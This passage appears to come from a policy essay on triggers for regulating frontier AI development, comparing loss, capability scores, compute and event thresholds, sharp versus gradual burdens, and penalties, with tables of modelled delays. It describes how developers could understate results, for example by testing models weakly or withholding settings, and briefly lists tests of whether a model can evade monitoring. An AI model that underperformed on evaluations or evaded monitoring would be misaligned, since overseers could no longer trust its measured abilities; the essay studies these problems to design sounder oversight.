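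These steps may also be less burdensome than they sound. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled how much they would delay the full automation of AI research and the arrival of dangerous abilities.

| Measure | Median delay in Lifland's model |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days after every improvement, starting in January 2027 | About two months until AI research is fully automated |
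| Wait of 14 days, kept up as AI accelerates | About two weeks until AI research is fully automated |
| Single six-week delay in pretraining | Two to three days until dangerous abilities arrive |

The ranges around these medians are wide, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. The six-week delay has so little effect because other research continues. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists the same problem among Anthropic's objections to a limit on loss, because developers could use the time to find better ways to train models. A burden this small gives a developer little reason to cheat, but it also adds little safety.

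### Comparing the triggers

The table sets out how a developer could most easily avoid each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | Easiest way to avoid the burden | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-measured score | Pretraining loss, or a developer's own weapons tests | Worsen the loss or test weakly | Someone with the model and the full test records |
| Outside score | Epoch AI's index | Withhold the strongest model or its best settings | Evaluators inside the company |
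| Input | 10^26 operations | Train more efficiently | Nobody needs to, since this is legal |
| Event | End of training | Redefine "finished," or relabel the research | Evaluators who can read internal logs |

When an outside group scores a model, the developer no longer controls the result but still controls access to the model. Anthropic measured Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public, so its score of 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra may be too low. An outside group that could use only the public version would have the same problem. To score unreleased models, outside evaluators would have to work inside the company.

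Events and inputs are easier to verify than abilities, because an inspector can check a date or a computing log without knowing how to draw out a model's full ability. But they are poorer guides to danger, so they are better suited to deciding when a developer must test, report or give evaluators access than to deciding when it must stop.

Kaplan would combine several measures. Loss would give early warning, and developers would also track capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the company would check the numbers. A rule that applied when either loss or capability crossed a limit could have applied to both GPT-4.5 and o3. A developer that wanted to cheat would also have to fake several numbers consistently. An unusual combination wouldn't prove cheating, though, since OpenAI's figures for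 o3 combined an ordinary loss with a high capability score for an innocent reason.

### Sharp limits and gradual ones

The size of the burden at each level matters as well as the choice of measure. Suppose a model has to wait 60 days if it scores at least five points above its developer's best released model. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, or 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, so it would have to wait. If Anthropic understated the score by two points, the reported improvement would be 4.9 points and the model would not have to wait at all. Two points is about the difference between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for o3, so an inspector would have trouble proving that Anthropic had lied.

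Now suppose the wait is ten days for each point. An honest report leads to a 69-day wait, and understating the score by two points still leads to a 49-day wait. The developer gains 20 days instead of 60, and the public keeps most of the protection.

Gradual burdens also reduce the penalty needed to deter small lies. If the $200 million burden arrives in ten steps of $20 million, and the chance of detection is still 10%, a $180 million penalty is enough to deter a developer from understating by one step. If the whole burden arrives at once, the penalty has to be $1.8 billion. A developer that understates by all ten steps still saves $200 million, but a larger lie should be easier to detect.

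A burden that rises gradually limits the harm from each small distortion, but it can make distortion more common because it gives every developer a reason to understate its results. A burden that begins at a threshold mainly tempts developers near that threshold. German banks underestimated default risk even though their capital requirements rose gradually with their estimates of it.

A regulator could reduce shading by applying the rule to the top of a score's confidence interval. The top of Epoch AI's interval for o3 was 148.5, so a limit of 149 would not have applied. If the interval had been twice as wide, its top would have been about 150 and the limit would have applied. Developers would therefore have a reason to test more thoroughly and narrow the interval. This helps only with random error, because a developer that tests weakly on every task can still get a low score with a narrow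 interval.

Not every burden can increase gradually. Thieves who copy a model's weights have the whole model, so security that is half as good may give much less than half the protection. But a developer can add monitoring, restrict which staff use a model and lengthen waiting times in steps before it has to halt. Pachocki's successive limits would divide development into stages, but developers would still have to stop completely at each limit and would be strongly tempted to report a result just short of it. They could soften the first limit by agreeing to add extra monitoring at a loss of 0.72, restrict internal use at 0.71 and halt at 0.70. A developer that reported a loss of 0.71 when it was really 0.70 would then avoid the halt but not the other two measures.
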